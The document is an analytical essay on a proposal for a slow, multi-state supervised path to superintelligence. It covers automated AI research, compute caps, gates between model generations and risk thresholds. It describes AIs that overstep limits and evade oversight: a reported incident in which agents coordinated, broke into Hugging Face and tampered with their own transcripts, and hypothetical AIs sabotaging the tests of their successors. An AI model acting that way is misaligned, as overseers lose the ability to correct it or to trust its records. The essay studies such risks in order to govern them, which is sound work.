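# Could the path to superintelligence be slowed and supervised by several states, with the benefits shared?

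## The proposal and what its terms mean

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but the leading AI companies are trying to automate AI research, so that AI systems would design better successors, which would in turn design even better ones. Among people who take this prospect seriously, some want states to ban it, some want their own country to build it first, and some would leave the matter to the companies. A less familiar option is for several states to let development continue toward superintelligence, but slow it down, supervise it together and share the benefits.

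The proposal appears in one sentence at the end of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper on national security by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the paper's strategy as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, none of which is a plan for building superintelligence. According to the paper's conclusion, "a slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could proceed toward superintelligence in a period of economic growth and détente, with a low risk tolerance and negotiated benefit-sharing. The paper uses "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research that AIs carry out entirely by themselves.

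The sentence contains five conditions. Growth and détente mean that the work would start when states are getting richer and their rivalry has eased. A slow pace means deliberately holding the research below the speed that the machines could reach. Multilateral supervision means that several states, through a body or other arrangement, can inspect the work and have some power to stop it. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of losing control that a decision-maker would accept and still go ahead. The proposal calls for a low tolerance, and the paper elsewhere cites a precedent of three in a million. Benefit-sharing is an agreed division of what advanced AI yields, which may be income, access, technology, security or a say in decisions.

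These conditions depend on one another. Inspectors can only keep up if the pace is slow, and a state that trails in AI has little reason to accept a slow pace unless it gets a share of the benefits. "Could" here means that such a path is possible under favourable circumstances, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely, or that anyone should set out on it now.

### What counts as a recursion

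*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, repeats that paper's definition: "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". The original paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer then makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

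A million researchers do not make progress a million times faster, because they duplicate one another's work and have to wait for experiments and chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore base their case on a far smaller speed-up. Even a tenfold increase, they argue, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A supervising committee that met once a month would then have the equivalent of ten months of change at the old pace to review at each meeting.

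A recursion is a feedback process in technological development, not just one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the statistician I. J. Good had such a process in mind when he suggested in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable ones. The process can run through many AI agents, automated evaluators and data centres at once. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in "recursive self-improvement", the older name for the same idea, means only that the process feeds back into itself. It can do so through better code, chip designs and training data, or through a better division of labour among many AIs. An inspector who looked only for an AI editing its own source code would miss most of this.

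Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The term describes how fast the results come, whereas "recursion" describes who does the research. The proposal asks for a recursion without an explosion, so it only makes sense if the first can happen without the second. In theory it can, because a recursion would level off if each improvement were harder to find than the last, and people could also ration the chips used by the AIs doing the research. A recursion that runs fast enough for long enough would soon leave human abilities far behind.

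*A Definition of AGI* (2025) also requires the research to succeed. It defines "recursive AI" as AI that conducts the whole research cycle and thereby creates markedly more advanced systems without human input. By this definition, a fleet of AIs that worked unattended for a year and found nothing would not qualify. The definition without this requirement is better for supervision, because inspectors need to know that the process has started before they know how well it works.

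In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Hendrycks distinguished superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and "transformative" AI. Definitions of AGI shift, but it roughly means AI that matches a typical person at intellectual tasks. "Transformative" often refers to economic impact, which red tape or slow procurement can hold back for years. Superintelligence refers only to ability, so the partners in a joint project could reach it well before there was much income to divide.

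### A laboratory where people approve every step

Suppose that a laboratory's AI systems propose the experiments, write and run the code, read the results and draft the plan for the next model, while a member of staff reads and approves a summary at each step. This seems not to be a recursion under the definition just quoted, because a person approves each step and the research is therefore not "fully autonomous". But Hendrycks and Khoja also describe a recursion as a time when human oversight "would be minimal", and approving a summary may be very minimal oversight.

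*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the automation of AI research more finely, into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making is divided again into setting the direction and authorising consequential steps, such as a costly training run or a deployment. The report defines the handoff to AI as complete once no human directs, executes, reviews or authorises anything. In the imagined laboratory, humans still authorise consequential steps and do a little of the review, and AI does everything else.

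The value of that remainder depends on the person approving. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers either to approve it without proper scrutiny or to pass the review to more AIs. They cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a long commentary on the paper, draws attention to the word "meaningful" in the paper's phrase "meaningful human control", on the grounds that people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have lost it.

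A laboratory is doing AI-assisted research if the person approving the work understands it well enough to refuse for a reason, and if the work stops when they refuse. This is true however small the human share of the labour. If either condition fails, the laboratory is running recursive self-improvement, and the human approval is a formality. A laboratory can slip from AI-assisted research into recursive self-improvement without changing any procedure, simply because the AIs became faster or their work became harder to follow.

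The same case shows a tension in the proposal's wording. A recursion is fully autonomous, but the proposal calls for a supervised one without explaining how the two terms fit together. The most natural reading is that AIs do the research, including the daily choice of what to try next, while people outside the process decide whether it may start, how fast it may go and whether the next generation may be built. In Pistillo and colleagues' categories, this is an unfinished handoff, because people deliberately keep the power of authorisation.

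| Arrangement | Executes the research | Reviews it | Sets the direction | Authorises major steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Mostly AI | People | People | People |
| Recursion behind a rubber stamp | AI | AI | AI | People, in name |
| Supervised recursion | AI | AI, with outside inspectors | AI, within agreed limits | People from several states |
| Unsupervised recursion | AI | AI | AI | AI |

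There is also no natural moment at which one row becomes another. The companies' own scale for automation has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and work moves up it task by task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, objected early on that the paper never precisely defines the activity it forbids. Hendrycks had offered "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that AI's contribution to research rises smoothly, so a state can approach the line in steps too small for anyone to act on.

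Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a sharp line, much as laws requiring "reasonable" conduct do. That is a fair answer for a state trying to deter a rival, but it helps less with a joint programme. The supervisors have to know exactly when their authority begins, and a laboratory that doesn't want supervision can always say that its staff are still in charge.

### Losing control

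For the proposal, the loss of control that matters is one in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system or a population of them. Pistillo and colleagues use the term more broadly to include temporary losses, and they call an event "bounded" if it could do great damage but people could still contain it, perhaps at great cost. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work in isolation on a security test, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and, as Chan and colleagues recount, tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI moved to contain them. This serious accident counts as a loss of control only under the broader definition. States that agree on a "low risk tolerance" would have to say which definition they mean, because bounded accidents have already happened and their probability could not be called tiny.

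Developers could lose control of a recursion if an AI whose goals differ from what they intended influenced the training of its successor, or sabotaged the tests that would reveal the problem. The successor would then be more capable, and its goals would be no closer to the intended ones. Chan and colleagues note that the people who might have caught the fault meanwhile lose both the opportunity and the expertise to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a full-speed recursion to end in loss of control by default, and they call a project to carry one out "currently ill-advised".

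Slowing down solves only part of this problem. It gives people time to look, but they still have to know what to look for, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin to appear at today's pace. The paper suggests some measures for controlling recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that they would be enough, and says that good answers would be a reason to move forward rather than a reason for a standoff. That seems right, and it matters for the closing sentence, which rests on the unstated assumption that such answers will have been found.

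### The strategies the authors reject

Deterrence, the first of the strategy's three parts, rests on a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a recursion in a rival state as a clear reason for such sabotage. The paper's final recommendation of a recursion, even a distant one, can be reconciled with this threat. If every great power can wreck the others' projects, none can finish without the others' consent, and the slow path outlines terms they might accept. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that the standoff should hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

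The paper compares this proposal with three other strategies. One of them, a hands-off strategy, places no restraint on developers or on the spread of their models. The paper rejects it as neither credible nor coherent for national security, since the same systems that help a business can help a terrorist or a hostile army. On the slow path, by contrast, outsiders could halt the most consequential research.

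Their objection to a voluntary moratorium, whether it begins at once or when tests reveal some dangerous ability, is that states would not keep it. Armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. On the slow path, work continues and the participants get something for their restraint, but it also needs verification. If states could check that a rival's recursion was slow, they could presumably also check that it was not happening, so the objection does not apply to an enforced halt. MIRI wants something close to an enforced halt, with limits on advanced chip production or on the concentration of computing power, well before automated research begins. The dispute between supporters of an enforced halt and supporters of a slow recursion is about whether the benefits of the slow recursion justify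 its remaining risk.

The last strategy the paper rejects is monopoly, in which one state races to superintelligence, perhaps through an American "Manhattan Project", and then dictates terms. The paper argues that rivals would spot the data centres and attack them before the work was complete, because they would be subjugated if the project succeeded and would share in the catastrophe if it slipped out of control. Mowshowitz finds this too confident, because states have rarely launched preventive strikes even when strategy favoured them, and a rival would have to believe in superintelligence very firmly to risk a war over it. If he is right, an attempt at monopoly is less likely to provoke an attack than the paper claims, and the leading state has less reason to settle for a slower, shared project.

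Sharing does not entirely avoid the problem of monopoly. The paper lists an international consortium, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, as a less prominent variant of the monopoly strategy. A joint laboratory that alone reached superintelligence would hold the same overwhelming power as a national one, and how that power was used would depend on who governed the laboratory.

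### What the authors leave open

The proposal's terms do not specify who would supervise the development of superintelligence. An international agency with its own laboratory could do it, or national laboratories could admit each other's inspectors. The terms also leave open which states would belong and whether one of them could stop the work alone.

The paper does not specify what the supervisors would check or put a number on "slow". It gives a tenfold speed-up as an example of danger, but does not make clear whether twice today's pace would be acceptable or only something below today's pace.

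The closing sentence also leaves open what states would share. Sharing income is compatible with the nonproliferation part of the paper's strategy, but sharing the technology itself may conflict with it. That part aims to keep model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, out of the wrong hands, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

In the conclusion, states agree because AI makes them richer, their leaders see more to gain from trade than from rivalry, and relations thaw. Hendrycks and Khoja rely more on pressure, expecting the threat of sabotage to push reluctant states toward transparency. The two motives could work together, but they fail in different circumstances, and a slow recursion might have to outlast any particular thaw. The proposal does not specify what should happen to a half-finished recursion if the thaw ends first.

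## What sets the speed of automated AI research, and how it could be slowed

To keep recursive self-improvement slow, supervisors would have to weaken the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. A simple growth model that economists first used for ordinary research and development gives a fair idea of which limits would work and which would lose their effect over time.

### The feedback loop in numbers

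Let A stand for software efficiency, which measures how little computing power (compute) a developer needs to train an AI of a given ability. When A doubles, the same ability costs half the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let E stand for research effort, meaning the combined work of people, AIs and the chips they use for experiments. Software then improves at the rate

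dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^c

where k sets the starting speed. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is zero, constant effort improves the software by the same percentage every year. If b is above zero, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better. The number c measures how much progress extra effort buys. At c = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and a lower c means that researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work.

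Suppose AIs do all the research and effort rises in proportion to A. The software's percentage growth rate is then k × A^(c−b). As the software improves, this rate rises if c is larger than b and falls if c is smaller, even if no human slows the research.

If b = 0.5 and c = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, so the next doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the infinite series of doublings adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. No real process reaches infinity, so something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, would have to limit growth before month 41.

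If effort stays constant instead, with the same b and c, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Effort grows with the software | Effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| First ten together | 40 months | 75 years |

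So limiting research effort breaks the loop without forbidding progress itself. This depends on b being above zero, which seems a safe assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more researchers to keep growth steady, and studies of AI software suggest the same pattern.

It also matters when supervisors fix the level of effort. If they do so only after the third doubling, the next three doublings take 6, 8.5 and 12 months, so the software becomes another eight times as efficient in a little over two years before progress slows to its original pace.

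### How strong the feedback is now

In practice, research effort does not rise in strict proportion to software. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three links: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much more capable AI becomes when software improves, and how much research effort a more capable AI adds. The product of the three must exceed one for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

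The first link corresponds to c divided by b, which they estimate by comparing growth rates. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and chips, so the ratio is about 1. The worked example above used a ratio of 2, which makes it rather more explosive than their central estimate.

For the second link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Historically, each doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume the same gain for each doubling of software efficiency. Acceleration then requires each point to add at least 15% to research effort, which means that effort must double whenever software efficiency does.

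The third link is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a related model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, a little under 60% of the strength the feedback would need.

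That fourfold gain is probably too high, because it is based on what staff say about their own work, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the 9% return is an average over a period in which the return was rising, so the newest models may well be above it. The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of growth in software efficiency range from 1.5 times a year for small training runs to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. Using 10 instead of 3, with the other numbers unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Using 2.5, an estimate for large runs, raises the threshold to 18%.

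Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models in the studies so far. Cunningham and colleagues call their own result a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so it would be rash to take it as assurance that a recursion started today would stay slow by itself.

### What AI already does in the laboratories

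Direct evidence shows that AI does more of the work of AI research each year, but not how much this speeds up the research as a whole. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an AI can easily write more of them than a problem needs.

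Anthropic also compared research decisions made by its models with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not disclose the starting share.

METR also tested the effect of spending more on AI researchers. It had agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that amateurs and professionals compete to train faster, and compared their cost with that of human contributors, who need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars per run they found almost nothing more, whereas human progress continued. Cunningham and colleagues liken this to picking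 apples, where the low ones go quickly and a longer search brings in little. If this holds for research in general, a laboratory with 10,000 copies of one AI researcher would get much less than 10,000 times the output of a single copy. However, the result comes from one task, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents could not.

AI's uneven abilities could also produce bursts of progress that die out. For example, AIs might become excellent at optimising the low-level programs that run on chips. If those programs already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, perfecting them can only double their speed, and then the burst ends. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, and hardly at all elsewhere. Supervisors who watched for economic effects would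 miss it, and it could still produce AIs that do the research behind the next step.

In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI might be able to build its successor without doing so much faster than people do.

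### Whether experiments hold everything up

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of released models and the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the stock of chips grew threefold, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

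How much this would slow them depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. A 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this using changes in the relative cost of staff and chips, but the results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An AI that reasons well might pick the one promising experiment out of a hundred. But if nobody can tell in advance which ideas work at scale, it would still have to run most of the experiments.

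A second argument for a bottleneck is that the gains from better algorithms may depend on the size of the final training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been faster for large runs than for small ones, at a factor of about 2.5 a year against 1.5. In an extreme version of this argument, the available training compute limits how capable an AI can become, however good the algorithms are. Freezing the size of training runs would then eventually stop progress.

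Cunningham and colleagues raise a good objection to their own use of this finding. Companies have had more chips every year, so they have looked for algorithms that do well with more chips. Under a permanent cap, they would look for algorithms that do well with few, as university laboratories already do. The historical record is therefore weak evidence of how a recursion would behave under a cap.

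Whether experiments are a bottleneck matters for the proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang because it affects both how much a recursion would need supervision and how easy it would be to supervise. If experiments are a bottleneck, the recursion would be slower, and supervisors could also control it by controlling chips. Otherwise, it would be faster, and controlling chips, the most obvious way to control it, would be less effective.

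### Caps on training compute

The simplest limit to write into a treaty is a ceiling on the size of a single training run, measured in total operations (FLOP). Suppose several states agree on 10^25 FLOP. If the ceiling stays the same while software efficiency triples each year, then after three years a run of that size can produce an AI as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 27 times the compute, at the start.

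The cap is hard to set because the rate of software progress is uncertain. If software improves 1.5 times a year, a run at the cap after three years would be equivalent to one of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap was set. At 10 times a year, it would be equivalent to one of 10^28 FLOP, a thousandfold increase. To hold ability steady under the middle estimate, the states would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. By then, many more organisations would be able to carry out runs at the cap.

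The cap on training becomes less effective over time because it restricts only the last step of the process. Developers can still run experiments below the cap and search for better algorithms. If AIs took over that search and sped it up tenfold, the cap would weaken as much in less than four months as it otherwise would in three years. The cap also doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model a developer can run.

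A training cap can still delay progress, perhaps by quite a lot if progress depends on scale. Large runs are also probably easier for outsiders to notice than small ones. But on its own, a cap would suit a short delay better than a slow recursion lasting many years.

### Limits on the research itself

A limit on all the compute that a laboratory uses for research would constrain the research process as well as the models it produces. The limit would have to be an absolute amount, because the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and a rule that allowed research a fixed share of them would let research compute more than triple annually. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, so the limit would have to hold even as laboratories became more able to afford to exceed it. It would also be harder to check than a ceiling on large runs, because experiments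 are often small and a laboratory could try to move them to other data centres or describe them as ordinary commercial work.

Supervisors might instead limit the number of automated researchers, but a count of copies means little if each new model is a better researcher than the last. Cunningham and colleagues treat the effective AI workforce as the quantity of chips multiplied by a factor for quality. They estimate that one additional point on the capabilities index is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more researchers on the same chips. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would then be equivalent to having 11 to 120 times as many. That range is wide, and the estimates behind it combine two older studies of different tasks, so they should be treated with caution. They still indicate clearly enough that better models increase the effective workforce, so a cap on automated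 researchers would have to specify which model does the research and shrink whenever a better one replaces it.

The same calculation suggests that supervisors could watch the share of the research budget spent on running AIs. In this model, that share affects how much an extra point of ability adds to research effort. Even with the most favourable estimate of quality, acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if the share reaches about half. The 9% figure from Anthropic's survey would imply that it is already nearly 30%, which is more than Cunningham and colleagues think likely, so one of the estimates must be off. The share would be worth knowing in any case, but no company publishes it.

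Human review slows automated research by adding a step that machines cannot speed up. Suppose one stage of a project used to take ten days, including one day for a person to judge the results. Even if AIs cut the other nine days to nothing, the review would still take a day, so the work could go at most ten times as fast. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the same tenfold speed-up to illustrate the danger. To limit the speed-up to a factor of two, the review would have to last five days.

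Requiring human review of each step sets a firm limit on speed as long as reviewers examine the work and the size of a step stays the same. Laboratories under pressure could submit a thousand experiments as a single step, or approve steps with little scrutiny, while formally complying with the rule. The rule therefore needs to define a step and set a minimum time for reviewing it.

### A gate between generations

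The remaining option is to require approval for each successor model. A laboratory may use an approved model for research, but may not use that research to build and deploy a successor until supervisors agree. This interrupts the loop at the point where better software becomes a better researcher. It also keeps people in charge of authorisation, as supervised recursion requires.

However, a gate that opens on fixed dates would not keep progress slow. Suppose it opens once a year, the approved model does all the research in between, and the software doubles in the first year. With b = 0.5 and c = 1, as before, the software improves by factors of 2.5, 3.7, 7.8 and 36 in the next four years. Progress slows within each year because research effort is constant. But each opening puts a more capable model to work, so the jump that supervisors have to assess grows each time.

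Tying the gate to the size of the step would be safer. If research stops after each doubling of software efficiency, and every review takes six months, efficiency can double at most twice a year, no matter how capable the researchers become. This also gives one way to quantify "slow". Software efficiency now triples each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months. A gate that allowed one doubling in that time would hold a recursion to roughly today's pace of software progress, and one that allowed a doubling every 15 months would halve that pace.

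Research has to stop during the review, or the laboratory must at least keep what it finds in those months out of the next model. Otherwise discoveries would accumulate and all enter the next model at once. The number of chips would also have to stay fixed, because a laboratory could pair a small software advance with a far larger model. A limit on research compute would make both rules easier to keep, so a gate and a compute limit would work better together than either would alone.

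Such a gate also needs an agreed way to measure a doubling, and current estimates of the annual rate differ by more than a factor of six. Companies have most of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish with little downside, including the compute behind each model, research spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that came from AI. The researchers want these figures to predict an acceleration, but supervisors would need much the same ones to enforce a speed limit.

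### Attempts to slow down so far

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers asked for such tools in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324 and lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

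The signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they want the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They also write that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They do not yet ask anyone to slow down, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the signatories' request and would go somewhat further.

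The letter is good evidence that many people close to the work expect automated research to accelerate and want the ability to restrain it, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular restraint. "Pace" could refer to a training cap, a limit on experiments or a gate, and each would hurt some companies more than others. An employee who favours having the option to slow down may still object to using it.

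In the days after the letter appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. But according to the article, each company would prefer the whole field to move more slowly and would lose by slowing down alone. Rival states face a similar problem on a larger scale.

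Governments have already imposed some delays. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar abilities to those that had prompted the earlier restrictions. These cases show that a state can hold back a leading company's product at short notice. But the developer can still use a delayed model in its own laboratory, where a recursion would take place. At most, the delay reduces the revenue that pays for more chips.

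Local opposition to data centres has also restricted compute, though less deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. These cancellations restrict compute regardless of its intended use, so they affect hospitals' software as much as automated research.

A company can also pause its own training. A pause of a few weeks would show that its managers can stop an expensive project and that the business can survive it, both of which critics of pacing often doubt. The effect on the company's own progress is small. If software efficiency triples each year, a month of progress raises it by about 10%, so the company can make up for a lost month by using 10% more compute in its next run. If its staff and AIs continue with small experiments during the pause, it may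 lose even less.

The effect on the whole field is smaller still, because competitors keep working and the company that paused can learn from what they publish. In the growth model, a short pause by one firm slightly delays that firm's progress but does not change b, c or anyone else's research effort. To slow the field, the leading developers would all have to hold down their research effort at the same time, for years, under a limit that covered experiments and automated researchers. A pause of a few weeks hardly tests whether they could do this, because the temptation to break a limit grows with the gap between the permitted speed and the possible speed, and a few weeks is too short for that gap to widen.

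## How low a risk of losing control would be low enough

A slow pace would give supervisors time to examine each new generation of AI, but they would still need a rule for deciding whether to allow the next one. The proposal's rule is a low risk tolerance. Applying this rule requires distinguishing three quantities that people often confuse in public debate.

The true risk is the chance that people would lose control if the work went ahead, and nobody can observe it directly. The estimated risk is what a particular team concludes from tests, theory and argument. The accepted risk is the highest risk a decision-maker will tolerate, which they can compare only with the estimate. Research can improve the estimate, but the tolerance is a choice about what is worth the risk. A government that accepts only a one-in-a-million risk can still expose everyone to a 10% risk if its estimate is badly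 wrong.

### Compton's three in a million

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as their precedent. Some of its scientists feared that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. According to the paper, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory, asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable. Compton answered three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower.

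The historical basis for this number is weak. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), places the conversation in the summer of 1942, but the paper places it after the defeat of Nazi Germany. In the memoir, Compton wants a firm conclusion that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea, and gives no figure. The figure of three in a million comes from an interview with him that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Hans Bethe, who did early calculations on the question, later insisted that ignition was impossible, so giving it a probability made no sense. The memoir's version may be the better precedent for AI, because it makes the decision depend on an argument that other physicists could check.

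The paper also calls Compton's figure a "6σ" threshold. Sigma is the standard deviation of a bell curve, and the chance of landing more than six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion. Three in a million corresponds to roughly 4.5 sigma. The label probably comes from Six Sigma, a quality-control method in manufacturing, which allows 3.4 defects per million because it assumes that a production line drifts by 1.5 standard deviations over time. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, but if a treaty required "six sigma" safety, its parties could interpret the limit in two ways that differ by a factor of about 3,000.

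Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rival states would accept far more risk than either reading allows. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials who found defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's figure of three in a million. In the worst case, where losing control kills all eight billion people alive, Compton's figure amounts to 24,000 deaths on average and a 10% risk to 800 million. If three states ran independent projects at 10% each, the chance that at least one lost control would be 27%.

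The paper calls for a tolerance "near" Compton's threshold and below 10%, which is a wide range. A tolerance of one in a thousand, for example, is over 300 times Compton's figure but only a hundredth of 10%.

### Risk over many generations

A limit must also specify whether it applies to each generation of AI or to the whole recursion. A recursion passes through many generations, and people could lose control of any of them. If each generation carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through 20 of them safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of losing control.

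| Risk per generation | Total after 5 generations | Total after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 1.5 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |

Officials could therefore approve 20 generations that each seemed fairly safe and still reach the double-digit total risk that the paper warns against. To keep the total risk to three in a million, they would have to hold the risk from each generation below about 1.5 in ten million. A total of 1% would allow about one in 2,000 per generation.

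The number of generations depends partly on how supervisors define a step. Halving the permitted step doubles the number of generations, and if each then carries half the risk, the total risk stays the same. Smaller steps help only if people catch faults they would have missed in a larger one.

The table assumes that the risk is the same for every generation. If the main danger were a flaw that would appear immediately, surviving the first generation would lower the estimated risk for all the others. But an AI with unwanted goals may have no opportunity to act on them until it is much more capable, in which case the safety of early generations is weak evidence that the fifteenth will be safe.

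### Whether anyone could show that the risk is so low

Supervisors who adopted Compton's figure of three in a million as their limit could not confirm by trial that the risk was below it. They would need about a million trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that. Twenty generations of AI systems without a loss of control would only support the claim, at the same confidence, that the risk per generation is below 14%.

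Other industries do work with very low risk targets. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours either, so they measure how often its parts fail and combine the rates. If a plane crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in a thousand hours, the plane will crash once in a billion hours. When a crash reveals a type of failure nobody had listed, engineers correct the calculation.

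This method doesn't transfer well to a recursion. In the MIRI report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Engineers therefore have no list of parts with known failure rates. Safeguards may also fail together, for instance if a company uses the same model to do the research and to monitor it. And as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking the disaster itself.

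A theoretical argument can support a lower figure than experience can, but only if it is sound. Suppose a report's estimate of the risk from the next generation is one in a million. The supervisors think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious error, in which case they would put the risk at 10%. Their overall estimate should then be about one in 10,000, more than 30 times Compton's limit. To get below the limit, they would have to put the chance of such an error at under one in 50,000. Probably no assessment of today's AI systems deserves that much confidence.

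### Safety cases

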